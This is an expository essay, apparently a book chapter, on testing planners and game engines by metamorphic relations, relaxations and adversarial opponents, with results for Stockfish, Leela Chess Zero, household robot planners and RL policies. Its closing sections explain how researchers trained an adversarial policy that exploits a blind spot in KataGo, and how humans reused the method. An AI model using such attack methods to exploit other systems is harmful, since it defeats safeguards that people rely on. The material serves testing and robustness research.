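The tests in the previous section require a known correct answer, but nobody has one for most chess positions. Chess engines play better than anyone who might test them, so if an engine scores a position at +0.66, no tester can say that the score should have been +0.50 or that another move was best. Software testers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is any means of determining the correct output.

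Metamorphic testing compares a program's outputs with each other, so it can find errors even when the correct outputs are unknown. Suppose a forecaster gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning the World Cup and a 40 per cent chance of surviving the group stage. We don't know either true probability, but a team can't win the tournament without surviving the group stage, so at least one forecast is wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses a similar example to explain the idea.

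The rule that links the two outputs is a metamorphic relation. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Kuo et al., 2018) defines such relations as necessary properties of the function under test. If a correct program could break the rule, a violation does not prove that the program is faulty.

### Relations between chess positions

Méndez, Benito Parejo and Núñez García (2023) built a tool that automatically tests chess engines using such relations. Some of the relations follow from the rules of chess, under which certain changes to a position can't affect who is winning.

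| Relation | Change to the position | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Axis symmetry | Reflect the board from left to right | Same score |
| Diagonal symmetry | Reflect the board across a long diagonal | Same score |
| Colour mirror | Swap the colours, turn the board round and give the move to the other side | Same score for the side to move |
| Better piece | Replace a side's piece with a stronger one | That side's score doesn't fall |
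| Suggested move | Play the move the engine recommends | Nearly the same score |

The colour mirror works in any position. The axis symmetry works only when neither side can still castle, and the diagonal symmetry works only when there are no pawns, because pawns move in one direction.

The last two relations are less reliable, because a stronger piece can occasionally hurt the side that has it. Suppose White has a king on c2 and a rook on c8, Black has a king on a1 and a rook on d4, and Black is to move. White wins this endgame. If White has a queen on c8 instead of the rook, Black gives check on c4, and White must take the rook, which draws the game by stalemate.

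The suggested-move relation has a different weakness. If the engine searches ten plies deep both before and after the move is played, the second search reaches one ply further into the game and ends with the other side's move. The parity effect alone can change the score.

Méndez and colleagues didn't expect two scores to match exactly, so they allowed a relative tolerance δ and an absolute tolerance ε. With x and y as the two scores in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), adjusted so that they should be equal, a pair violates the relation only if it exceeds both tolerances:

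|x − y| / (|x| + |y|) > δ and |x − y| > ε

The relative tolerance allows for differences between scores that are both very high. An engine that scores one version at +1,000 and the other at +1,100 evaluates both as winning, whereas +50 and +150 indicate a slight edge and a comfortable advantage.

| Scores | Absolute difference | Relative difference | Violation at δ = 0.05, ε = 10 | Violation at δ = 0.5, ε = 100 |
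|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 1,100 | 100 | 0.05 | No | No |
| 50 and 150 | 100 | 0.50 | Yes | No |
| 66 and 217 | 151 | 0.53 | Yes | Yes |

The bottom row shows the actual scores Stockfish 15 gave to a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games and to its colour mirror, after searching each to a depth of 20.

Méndez and colleagues ran Stockfish 15 on more than 40,000 positions and found non-negligible deviations for every relation. They concluded that the tool could identify issues in what was widely regarded as the best chess engine. They didn't establish the cause, but they suspected that the engine examined moves in a different order in the two versions of a position.

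### Deeper searches and real positions

The experiment's results were hard to interpret because Stockfish searched only ten plies deep and most of the positions were endgames, checkmate problems or random arrangements of pieces. Only about 600 came from real games. In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment, then varied the depth, the positions and the version of Stockfish.

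The original settings gave nearly the same results. At depth 10, the colour mirror produced violations in 30.93 per cent of positions at the tightest tolerance (δ = 0.05, ε = 10) and 10.48 per cent at the loosest (δ = 0.5, ε = 100). The better-piece relation produced very few violations. Running Stockfish twice on a single processor thread gave identical scores, so random variation between runs can't explain the violations.

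Deeper searches did not remove the violations on the original positions, although Martin and colleagues had expected them to. At depths of 15 and 20, the violation rate for the colour mirror rose by 6.9 percentage points on average across the tolerance settings, and the rate for the suggested move rose by 5.9. The rates for the two board symmetries each fell by less than 2 points.

At a depth of 10, the 600 positions from real games in the original collection produced more small violations of the colour mirror than the full collection but far fewer large ones, about 1 per cent at the loosest tolerance. For these positions, increasing the depth to 20 did help. Martin and colleagues also collected 21,000 positions from games on the website Lichess, played by everyone from amateurs to top grandmasters. At a depth of 20, violations of the axis symmetry averaged 3.4 per cent, and almost none remained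 once the absolute tolerance exceeded 30 centipawns.

Whether 30 centipawns matters depends on the position. Martin and colleagues interviewed four titled players. One said an advantage of 0.3 pawns can be significant in a quiet opening, while another said even a loss of five pawns can be acceptable in a chaotic position. All four considered a search depth of 10 too shallow for any use, and several said they normally wanted 25 or 30.

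The violations also appear and disappear as the search deepens, so testing at only one depth can miss them. With medium tolerances (δ = 0.25, ε = 25), the position from Carlsen's game failed the colour-mirror test at depths 10 and 11, passed it from 12 to 19, failed it again at 20, 22 and 24, and passed it from 25 to 30.

Martin and colleagues therefore searched 200 real positions without a depth limit, for up to 15 minutes each. For every position, they found a depth beyond which no violations occurred. They present this as a general property, but by the rule of three, up to 1.5 per cent of such positions could still be exceptions. A run of agreement can also end, as it did in Carlsen's game after eight consecutive depths.

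Changing the version of Stockfish made less difference. Stockfish 16 produced slightly fewer violations at depth 10, and its violations on real positions declined similarly as depth increased.

### Matching the order of moves

Chess programmers had already discussed why a mirrored position gets a different score. In *strange : evaluation differs with colors reversed*, a thread on a programming forum, tissatussa asked about it, and Hyatt recommended checking the static evaluation first. Dann Corbit did so with four equivalent versions of a position. Stockfish gave each of them 0.35 for the side to move, so the difference had to come from the search. According to Hyatt, flipping the board changes the order in which the program lists and searches its moves, which in turn changes how much it reduces the depth of each one.

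The earlier choice between winning a pawn and making a quiet move that prepares to win a bishop is an example. Suppose the program uses late move reductions, searching the first two moves on its list to full depth and each later move two plies less deeply. The preparatory move is second on the list in the original position, but in the mirror image it swaps places with another quiet move and becomes third, so it is searched less deeply.

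| Search | Score of the original | Score of the mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| Five plies | +3 | +1 |
| Five plies, without reductions | +3 | +3 |
| Seven plies | +3 | +3 |

At five plies, the reduction makes the engine miss the bishop's capture only in the mirror image. With two more plies, the engine finds the capture there too, and the violation disappears.

To test this explanation, Martin and colleagues made two versions of Stockfish that differed in how they ordered legal moves. The first sorted the moves in an arbitrary but fixed order. The second mapped each move back to the original position before sorting, so that it listed the mirrored position's moves in the matching order. They ran the first version on each position and the second on its mirror image, and counted a difference as explained only if it fell to exactly zero.

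| Positions | Depth | Differences removed, colour mirror | Differences removed, axis symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10 | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| Random | 20 | 10.0% | 9.7% |
| Lichess games | 10 | 64.5% | 67.8% |
| Lichess games | 20 | 4.9% | 5.4% |

At a depth of 10, the order of moves explained nearly all the score differences in random positions and about two-thirds of those in real ones. At a depth of 20, matching the order rarely made the scores identical.

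Martin and colleagues also tried a looser criterion, counting a difference as explained if it fell below 0.4 pawns. By that standard, move order accounted for about half the differences at depth 20. But half the Lichess positions already differed from their mirror images by 0.06 pawns or less at that depth, so the criterion is easy to meet.

Other parts of the program could explain some of the rest. Engines store search results in a table of limited size, and mirrored positions occupy different places in it, so the two searches may overwrite different results. A deep search fills more of the table than a shallow one. According to konsolas (2019), in *Why does stockfish randomise draw evaluations?*, Stockfish has also randomly added 1 to or subtracted 1 from the scores of drawn positions to help it avoid overlooking repetitions. A change that small would stop two scores from matching exactly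 but would not affect any violation at the tolerances above.

The largest differences at depth 20 occurred when Stockfish found a forced mate in one version of a position but not in the other. This happened in more than 3 per cent of the random positions and 0.4 per cent of those from Lichess. Matching the order of moves reduced the difference to less than 0.4 pawns in about 45 per cent of the random cases and 60 per cent of the Lichess cases, but Martin and colleagues couldn't explain the remaining cases.

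### Feature or bug

Martin and colleagues concluded that the violations are "not a bug, but a feature" of how modern engines search. An engine starts its search with little information about which moves are good, so it has to examine them in some arbitrary order. A programmer could make the order match in mirrored positions, but the extra computation would slow the engine without improving its play. The researchers found no sign that Stockfish's developers had acted on the original study.

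This verdict on the code is reasonable, since Stockfish does what its programmers intended. But the same relation can expose real programming mistakes when applied to the static evaluation alone. In tissatussa's discussion, a programmer called mjlef described comparing his engine Komodo's evaluations of flipped positions. When a queen and a rook stood behind the same pawn, Komodo detected their attack through it in one orientation but missed it in the other, depending on which piece its code found first. He fixed the mistake but noted that such fixes seldom make an engine much stronger.

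The verdict also doesn't show whether the search misses good moves. Martin and colleagues attribute the effect partly to alpha-beta pruning, but pruning alone can't produce it, because alpha-beta returns the same minimax value whatever the order of the moves. A full-width search to a fixed depth, with a symmetric evaluation and no stored results from other searches, would therefore give both versions of the position the same score. If the scores differ, the engine must be skipping moves, searching some less deeply than others or reusing results that depend on the order. The test therefore detects selective search, even when it doesn't reveal a fault in the program.

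At least one of the two scores must also differ from what a full-width search would return. In the bishop example, the 2-point difference reflects a missed option. In many other cases, the engine probably chooses the same move in both versions and only scores it differently. Positions where only one search found a mate look like better candidates for omissions, but many of them may be harmless too. Martin and colleagues reviewed some of the unexplained cases and found that one side usually had an overwhelming advantage, so the engine could have won without finding the mate.

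Fluri and colleagues applied similar relations to Leela Chess Zero, using 400,000 positions from master-level games and 400 rounds of Monte Carlo search for each position. In one serious violation, Leela recommended a rook move for Black and estimated Black's chance of winning at 68 per cent. After the move, its estimate dropped to zero because it had missed a reply that gave White a chance to force mate.

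Such large errors were rare, and more search made them rarer. Scores ran from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Playing the recommended move changed the score by more than 0.25 in 0.2 per cent of positions after 400 rounds of search, and in 0.03 per cent after 3,200.

### Comparing moves instead of scores

To look for omissions more directly, a tester can compare the moves the engine chooses in the two versions. This takes a few more steps:

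1. Search a position P to a fixed depth and record the chosen move, a.
2. Clear all stored results, search the mirrored position to the same depth, and translate its chosen move back through the symmetry. Call the result b.
3. If a and b are the same move, record no violation.
4. Otherwise, play each move in P, search both resulting positions much more deeply, and compare the scores.

The last step filters out harmless differences, where the two moves are equally good. If one move is clearly better, the engine probably missed it in the version where it chose the other. In the bishop example, move a is the quiet preparation and move b is the pawn capture. A deeper search scores them +3 and +1, so the mirrored search missed a move that was 2 points better.

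The engine also found the better move with the same evaluation and at the same depth, so a faulty evaluation is a less likely explanation. The deeper search is still an imperfect reference, but it only has to compare two moves, one of which it might not have examined otherwise.

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, used both ideas in Go. They added one or two meaningless stones to a position, such as a stone in territory that already belonged to one side, and checked whether the program still played well. Since Go positions often have several good moves, they counted a changed choice as a mistake only if it lowered the program's chance of winning. A stronger search with 800 rounds acted as the judge. To keep the added stones from misleading the judge too, Lan and colleagues gave it the best move from the original position,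 a, as a hint. If V is the judge's score for the planner and P′ is the altered position, they took the value of P′ to be

max( V(P′), V(P′ after a) )

By adding two stones, Lan and colleagues could make KataGo play a losing move in 58 per cent of the games they tested, when it searched 50 rounds per move. In one example, KataGo no longer killed a group of white stones because its prior for the killing move had become too low for the search to find it in 50 rounds. Lan and colleagues had to rely on the judge to confirm that the extra stones were meaningless, whereas the rules of chess guarantee that a mirrored position is equivalent.

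If n pairs of mirrored chess positions produce v clear disagreements of this kind, the engine missed a better move in at least v of 2n searches. Its miss rate is therefore at least

v / 2n

With 20 clear disagreements in 1,000 pairs, the rate is at least 1 per cent. The true rate may be far higher, because the test doesn't count positions in which both searches miss the same move.

### Blind spots that both versions share

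A blind spot will often affect both versions of a position. Suppose an engine misses the best move in 10 per cent of the positions in some class. If the misses depended only on arbitrary move order and were independent between the two versions, the engine would miss the move in exactly one version in 18 per cent of pairs. If a pruning rule caused all the misses and treated both versions alike, the engine's results would never differ between versions.

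One example is the earlier endgame with kings on c6 and d8 and a white pawn on d6, where null-move pruning without verification makes the search reject the winning pawn push. Mirroring the board left to right moves the kings to f6 and e8 and the pawn to e6, and the search rejects the same push for the same reason.

A programmer can change an engine so that it passes the test by being wrong in both versions of a position. If the engine in the bishop example always listed the quiet preparation third, both five-ply searches would return +1. The violation would disappear, but the engine would now miss the preparation in the original position as well. For the same reason, agreement beyond some depth doesn't show that either search is correct.

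Fluri and colleagues showed in practice that a chess engine's consistency is separate from its strength. They point out that a weaker program can "fail consistently". They compared Stockfish's neural-network evaluation with its older hand-written one, allowing each version to search 81,000 positions per decision. The neural-network version would win a large majority of games between the two, yet mirroring a position changed the score by more than 0.5 in 0.9 per cent of positions with the neural network and 1.0 per cent with the older evaluation.

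Reflecting the board or swapping the colours doesn't change which moves belong to the planner, so an engine that prunes its own moves more aggressively than its opponent's will do the same in the transformed position. A test can expose this kind of blind spot only if it changes which player is planning.

In the forced-move relation that Fluri and colleagues used, a position with only one legal move should have the same value as the position after that move. The engine plans for the player who must make the forced move in one search and for the opponent in the other. In the earlier example of parity pruning, the planner scored a position +1 when the bishop retreat was its own move and −3 when it was the opponent's. A tester can get both scores by searching that position, then going back one ply to a position where the other side's only legal move leads to it and searching one ply deeper.

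After reversing the sign, the tester has scores of +3 and +1 for the same position and knows something is wrong without knowing the best move. Positions with only one legal move are uncommon and often involve a check, so they are a poor sample of quiet play. A tester can instead allow only one first move in any position, as in the paired test for asymmetry, and compare the scores, so the paired test can be used where no reference answer exists.

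## Testing whether a plan could have been better

If a planner gives a chess position and its mirror image different scores, at least one score is wrong, but the tester doesn't learn what the planner should have done. A similar test can reveal a better plan when the planner is looking for the plan that minimizes some quantity, such as travel time. The tester makes the task harder, for example by adding a stop. If the planner's new plan takes less time than its original one, the original can't have been the best.

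*Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a simulated house. A robot told to go to the toilet wandered through several rooms and took 367 steps. When the researchers added an intermediate goal, it took only 113.

### Why a cheaper run is proof

Let C(p) be the cost of the original plan, C(q) the cost of the altered run, and C\* the lowest possible cost of the original task. If nothing in the world is random, the proof takes two lines:

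1. The altered run also completes the original task, so C\* ≤ C(q).
2. The altered run costs less than the original plan, so C\* ≤ C(q) < C(p), and the original plan wasn't the best.

The original plan wasted at least C(p) − C(q), which is 254 steps in the example. It may have wasted more, because the altered run may not be the best either.

The same reasoning applies when a tester forces an odd action or makes the goal stricter. The faulty plan is always the one for the easier task. For example, if a tester removes an obstacle and the planner's route gets longer, the new route is faulty because the old one is still open.

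Line 1 fails if the altered run doesn't meet the original goal. Anyone who picks up a pillow has also found it, so "pick up the pillow" is a valid stricter version of "find the pillow". "Pick up a cushion" isn't, because the robot might stop at a cushion near the door without finding the pillow. Line 1 also fails if the alteration opens a shortcut that the original world doesn't have. A tester can rule out both problems by replaying the altered run's actions in the original world and checking that they still meet the original goal.

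Testing is harder when outcomes are random, because a worse plan can finish first by luck. Suppose a robot's trip takes 10 minutes if a lift is waiting and 20 if it isn't, with equal probability, and an extra stop adds 2 minutes. The planner correctly leaves out the stop. But if a tester compares pairs of runs, one with the stop and one without, then in a quarter of pairs the lift will be waiting only for the run with the stop, which will finish first. A tester who counted each such pair as a fault would report a 25 per cent fault rate for a perfect planner. To avoid this, the tester can compare averages over many runs or make the same random events happen in both runs of each pair.

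The proof also doesn't account for what the planner could have known. Suppose a robot enters an unfamiliar house where the toilet is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. It tries the wrong door and takes 30 steps to reach the toilet. If an added stop had happened to lead it through the right door, it would have taken 12. A shorter route existed, but the robot had no reason to prefer it. Wu and colleagues count any plan as non-optimal if a better one exists, so their definition includes this kind of bad luck.

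### Four ways to alter a household task

Wu and colleagues built their tests into a framework called NoD-DGMT (NoD stands for "non-optimal decision"). They ran it in AI2-THOR, a simulator of household rooms, on four planners from the SPOC family. Each planner is a neural network that chooses one action at a time based on an instruction and what the robot perceives. Two of them, DINOv2 and SigLIP, are named after their image-processing networks. SigLIP-Nav was trained for navigation, and SigLIP-Det gets the correct object detections from the simulator.

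The framework uses four metamorphic relations. In each case the altered run should take at least as many steps as the original.

| Relation | What the tester changes | Average violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The robot heads for a different object for the first quarter of the original number of steps | 33.6% |
| Action | An unrelated action, such as raising the arm, replaces the one halfway through | 20.3% |
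| Condition | The camera's field of view shrinks to as little as 75 per cent of its width | 36.9% |
| Scene | Materials and lighting change, but the layout doesn't | 37.0% |

The narrower view counts as a stricter goal, because the robot has to bring the target into a smaller area.

Running every alteration that a relation allows would take too long, so NoD-DGMT picks the most extreme candidate, on the assumption that larger changes expose more varied faults. For the position relation, it chooses the stop farthest from the original route. For the action relation, it uses the language model GPT-4 to choose the action that differs most in meaning from the planned one. Of the other two relations, one uses the largest change in the condition, and the other uses the scene that looks least like the original.

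Wu and colleagues planned 200 pairs of runs for each relation and planner, and found violations in 31.9 per cent of cases on average. The framework gives no result for a pair if either run fails to complete its task. Rates such as 23.7 per cent can't come from exactly 200 pairs, so the published figures probably exclude those pairs.

The highest rate was 67.2 per cent, for SigLIP-Det on short tasks with the position relation. For most relations, the altered run took over 20 per cent fewer steps in the most common kind of violation. The planners therefore often missed much shorter routes.

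A planner with a lower violation rate isn't necessarily better. DINOv2 had the lowest average rate, 26.5 per cent, but Wu and colleagues say it performs worse than SigLIP on these tasks. A planner that fails the difficult tasks altogether may have fewer chances to be recorded taking a long route.

The paper compares NoD-DGMT with six other methods:

| Method | Average violation rate |
|---|---|
| Move, rotate or otherwise transform the environment | 27.3% |
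| Add obstacles | 20.3% |
| Start again partway along the route and compare with the rest of the original run | 12.2% |
| Look for places the robot visits more than twice | 5.1% |
| Change the network's weights at random (two versions) | 2.2% and 3.2% |

The introduction compares the 31.9 per cent with a baseline rate of 5.7 per cent. The 5.7 per cent matches the average of the last four baseline methods and leaves out the two strongest, which are also metamorphic tests. The average of all six is 11.7 per cent. The paper's other headline figure, a 16.8 per cent improvement over the best baseline, is the relative increase from 27.3 to 31.9 per cent, a difference of 4.6 percentage points.

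Most of this advantage seems to come from the selection of tests. Without it, the four relations averaged 27.6 per cent, almost the same as the best baseline. Wu and colleagues also measured variety by grouping the violations according to the robot's first view and its sequence of actions. Selection raised the number of distinct combinations per relation and planner by 18 per cent, from about 18 to 21. But the violation rate also rose, by 16 per cent, so the tests may have found more kinds of fault mainly because they found more faults.

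Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain many of the violations. If the robot's route varied substantially at random, slightly different weights should often have produced a shorter route, but they rarely did. This isn't conclusive, because changing the weights can also make a planner worse. Running each unaltered task twice would be a more direct check.

### Search, model or perception

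A violation shows that a better plan existed, but not why the planner missed it. The planner may have stopped searching too early, used a wrong model of what its actions do, or failed to recognise something in front of it. Only stopping too early is an omission in the sense used for chess programs. The SPOC planners don't build a search tree, so their long routes need another explanation.

Wu and colleagues looked at individual routes for clues. In one test, a robot took 149 steps to find a bed but only 44 when the lights were dimmed. They think the bed stood out better in the dimmer light, while in the original run the robot entered the right room without noticing it. In another, replacing a left turn with a right turn kept the robot away from a distracting corner and saved more than 40 steps. In a third, the robot recognised a chair it had at first overlooked when its view was narrowed,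 possibly because the chair filled more of the image.

These explanations are plausible, but they come from inspecting the routes afterwards. The results for SigLIP-Det suggest that poor recognition can't be the only cause. This planner has information about which objects are in view, yet changes in materials and lighting produced violations in 36.3 per cent of its cases, about the same as for the other planners. It still relies on images to navigate, so the changes may have affected its choice of route.

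As with chess programs, a tester can look for the cause by changing one component at a time. If the robot still takes the long route when given a correct map of the house and the target's location, perception isn't the cause.

### Using planted faults to choose tests

Planners that work from a written description of the task avoid the problem of perception, and some are meant to always return an optimal plan. In *Mutation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Optimality in AI Planning*, Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues (2024) argue that earlier research mostly checked whether such planners return valid plans and whether they find a plan whenever one exists. Their framework, MorphinPlan, tests whether the plans are optimal.

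A tester can do this by asking the planner to solve the task again from another state. If the planner can get from state s to state m at a cost of k, its plan from s should satisfy

C(s) ≤ k + C(m)

because going to m and continuing from there is one way to complete the task. The difficulty is choosing m, since a planning problem can have millions of states and most choices reveal nothing.

MorphinPlan uses mutation testing to help it concentrate on the states most likely to reveal a non-optimal plan. In mutation testing, a tester plants small faults in a program to find out which tests detect them.

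Suppose a robot can reach its charger in 6 minutes through a corridor or 9 minutes through a yard. The planner uses A\*, but the tester adds a fault that makes it estimate 8 minutes from the corridor entrance to the charger instead of the true 4. The entrance is 2 minutes away, so the planner estimates 10 minutes for the corridor route and chooses the yard route.

| Second starting point | Cost to get there | Planner's cost from there | Total | Original plan |
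|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor entrance | 2 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Yard gate | 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 |

Starting the planner at the corridor entrance exposes the fault, because it no longer has to decide whether to go there, but starting it at the yard gate doesn't. A tester who has tried both on the copy with the planted fault knows which one to use on the real planner. This works only to the extent that planted faults resemble real ones, since a planner with a different mistake might need a starting point that none of the planted faults would suggest.

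### Failing the easier task

Some plans can only succeed or fail, and a failure may have been unavoidable. For example, a car boxed in by traffic may crash whatever the driver does. A tester who counts every crash as a planning mistake will therefore include some crashes that no plan could have prevented.

*Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by comparing a situation with a relaxation of it, meaning a version that is at least as easy. Suppose a program drives safely past six cars but crashes when the tester removes one of them. The program could have avoided the crash by making the same moves as before and ignoring the gap. Its success in the harder situation proves that a safe plan exists, without any need to search for one.

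They tested policies, which are programs that choose an action directly from the current state. With P(s) for a policy's chance of failing from state s and P\*(s) for the lowest chance that any policy could achieve, the argument for a harder state s and an easier state t is

P\*(t) ≤ P\*(s) ≤ P(s) < P(t)

The policy is therefore worse than it needs to be at t. To avoid estimating these probabilities, a tester can fix the random events so that they are the same in both runs. If the policy then fails the easier run, some other policy would have succeeded under those events. But a policy can also fail this way because a sensible decision happened to turn out badly.

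Eniser and colleagues collected varied states by taking random steps through three games. For each state in which a policy failed, they tested the policy on up to 500 slightly harder versions to see whether it could succeed in any of them. The changes had to be small because a policy that fails in one state will rarely succeed in a much harder one.

- **Highway:** a car has to pass slower and faster traffic on a two-lane road. Removing a car makes the task easier.
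- **LunarLander:** a spacecraft has to land on its legs. Lowering the ground gives it more time.
- **BipedalWalker:** a two-legged robot has to cross rough terrain without falling. Smoother ground makes this easier.

In Highway, the other cars keep their speed and lane, so the same driving decisions must still work when one is removed. The other two changes are less certain to be relaxations, because the lander and the walker would have to adjust their actions to the new ground.

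Highway is also simple enough that one can calculate which failures were avoidable. With the random events fixed, the relaxation test found 71.2 of the 79.8 avoidable failures on average over eight trials. A simpler rule correctly identified 40.3. It flagged a failure when the policy's first action in the easier state differed from its first action in a harder state it had survived.

In LunarLander, a separate search found that at least half of the policy's failures were unavoidable, so counting every crash as a mistake would have at least doubled the number of mistakes. About 98 per cent of the LunarLander faults found with fixed random events were still faults when Eniser and colleagues estimated the chance of failure from repeated runs.

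Those estimates use only 50 runs for each state, which can cause false alarms when the test tries many harder versions. Suppose a policy fails 10 per cent of the time in some state, the lowest rate any policy could achieve there, and 20 per cent of the time in every harder version. If it fails in 5 of 50 runs in the original state, each harder version has a 1.8 per cent chance of showing fewer failures by luck. Over 500 versions, at least one almost certainly will, and the test would report a fault that doesn't exist. Eniser and colleagues considered 50 runs reasonable for their games, but left proper confidence limits for later work. In Highway, the repeated-run test reported 553.2 faults on average, compared with 588.7 from the exact calculation, so it doesn't seem to have produced many false alarms there.

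### Near matches and bounds

Eniser and colleagues had to work out by hand which changes made each game easier. Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, derive such comparisons automatically from the written description of a planning problem. They use simulation relations. One state simulates another if it can match every action available in the other state, and the same holds for the states that follow. The simulating state is then at least as easy as the other.

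Their method also allows the state under test to be slightly harder than the other one. If the best plan from t costs at most k more than the best plan from s, but the policy's plan from t costs more than k extra, then t has a better plan. With C for the policy's cost and C\* for the best possible,

C\*(t) ≤ C\*(s) + k ≤ C(s) + k < C(t)

For example, suppose k is 2, meaning that the best plan from t is at most 2 steps longer than the best plan from s. If the policy takes 10 steps from s and 15 from t, the best plan from t takes at most 12 steps, so the policy's plan from t is at least 3 steps longer than necessary. Without the margin k, the tester could compare s and t only when t was certainly no harder than s.

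Related tests exist for planners that route several robots at once without collisions. In *MET-MAPF*, Zhang and Liu used ten relations, including checks for unnecessarily long paths, and found that different relations expose different types of violation. *Metamorphic Fuzzing for Multi Agent Path Finding Algorithms* (2026) describes a tool that changes the map and the robots' positions, and looks for missing plans as well as poor ones.

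As with mirrored chess positions, passing these tests doesn't prove that a plan was the best. Suppose a planner wastes exactly ten steps on every task. If the best route takes 20 steps, or 24 with an added stop, the planner takes 30 and 34. It passes because the task with the added stop takes more steps, as it should.

Bounds on the best possible result can sometimes show whether a plan could have been better. *Debugging a Policy* (2022), which defines a bug as a situation in which another policy would do better, analyses pessimistic and optimistic bounds for this purpose. Any known plan, including the altered runs above, gives a pessimistic bound, because the best plan can't cost more. An optimistic bound is a cost that no plan can beat, such as the straight-line distance to the goal.

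Suppose a robot's goal is 18 metres away in a straight line, and there is a known route of 25 metres. A plan of 30 metres is certainly not the best, and one of 18 metres certainly is. A plan of 22 metres may or may not be. The tester would need to find a route shorter than 22 metres to show that the plan was wasteful, or raise the optimistic bound from 18 metres to 22 to show that it wasn't.

### Gimitest

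Setting up these comparisons can take a lot of programming, since many simulators don't let a tester choose the starting situation. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool for testing one or several policies that learned by trial and error. The tool puts a layer of code around an existing simulator. The tester writes a method that changes the situation whenever the simulator resets or the policy takes a step, and the tool runs the tests and logs the results. Besides metamorphic tests, it supports search-based tests, which look for starting conditions in which the policy fails, and adversarial tests, which feed the policy misleading observations, such as a false altitude.

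The tool can also have GPT-4 read a simulator's code, pick out settings such as gravity or the length of a pole, and write tests that vary them.

The tester still has to choose a relation that tests the quality of a plan. Gross and colleagues give an example of a metamorphic test in which a spacecraft should use more thrust when gravity increases. A violation would show that the policy hadn't adapted as expected, but not that a better landing was possible. To test for that, a tester could use the same layer to lower the ground under the spacecraft, as Eniser and colleagues did, and check whether the policy crashes there after landing safely on higher ground.

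## Training an opponent to find blind spots

A test on ordinary positions will usually miss a very rare error. Suppose a planner always goes wrong in one kind of position, which makes up one in a million of the positions in its normal games. A test set of 3,000 positions from those games has a 0.3 per cent chance of containing one of that kind. An opponent that can steer the game towards that kind of position could produce it in nearly every game.

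A program called an optimiser can produce such an opponent by trying many ways of playing and building on those that hurt the planner most. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes a simple case in which an adversary tries to make a model that generates chess moves without searching produce an illegal move. Checking every legal game up to some length would take far too long, so at each turn the adversary plays the legal move that scores highest on some measure, such as how uncertain the model becomes. This score guides the adversary even before the model has made its first illegal move.

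### The attack on KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They could run KataGo's neural network on any position but had no direct access to its weights. During a game, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

KataGo learned by playing about 57 million games against itself. The adversary learned from about a million games against KataGo, training only on its own moves. It also used Monte Carlo tree search, but it took KataGo's replies within the search from KataGo's own network. A search that assumes good replies will reject any trap that a good reply refutes, but the modified search can choose such a trap if KataGo's network tends to fall into it.

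An untrained adversary would lose every game to KataGo at full strength and learn little. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained it against an early version of KataGo that didn't search. They moved it to a harder opponent each time its win rate passed a threshold, ending with the strongest network, searching with 131,072 visits per move.

Their first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo without search, but only by getting it to pass too early under the scoring rules used for computer Go. Lan and colleagues objected that players don't normally score games this way. Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games in the next test. They then repeated the training against the protected program and got a second adversary, which won by capturing stones. It also beat KataGo without the added rule:

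| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout, and Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo needs only about 128 to play better than any human. The adversary beats KataGo by exploiting a particular weakness, but even with that much search it lost to one of the researchers, a Go novice, and ranked at about a beginner's level on a public server.

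### A ring of stones

In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary first builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group inside, but it plays elsewhere until the ring is lost. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

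Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the method from the adversary's game records and used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by someone else. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, though a human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. He beat both KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each was set to 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used the method against several more programs.

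The adversary won only 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, because it had trained only against KataGo and still used KataGo's network to predict the other programs' replies. Human players could adapt its general strategy to each program.

### Search or evaluation

The adversary's win rate fell from 100 to 72 per cent as KataGo searched more, so more search helps. The drop from 82 to 72 per cent could be chance, because each setting had only 50 games. At 10 million visits, KataGo also ran 1,024 search threads at once, which tends to weaken a search of a given size.

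The adversary's win rate could fall as KataGo searches longer even if KataGo judges rings no better. KataGo might form fewer rings, and the adversary's predictions become less accurate because they come from KataGo's network without search. To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits per move and returned to the last position in each where it could still have won. KataGo chose a winning move in two of the ten positions at 5,000 visits, five at 50,000 and eight at 500,000.

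Since the evaluation stayed the same, those eight errors count as omissions. But Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion visits for each of five positions from games it had lost at a million visits per move, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

The most likely explanation is that the fault starts in the learned evaluation. The network treats the ring as safe, so the search gets a correct score only from lines that come close to the capture. A longer search finds enough of those lines to change the chosen move if the capture is near, but if it is further away, nearly every line ends in a position the network misjudges. KataGo's network also lost every game when it played without search. Wang and colleagues found that a few of the network's internal signals differed sharply between a ring and a nearly identical position with the ring broken.

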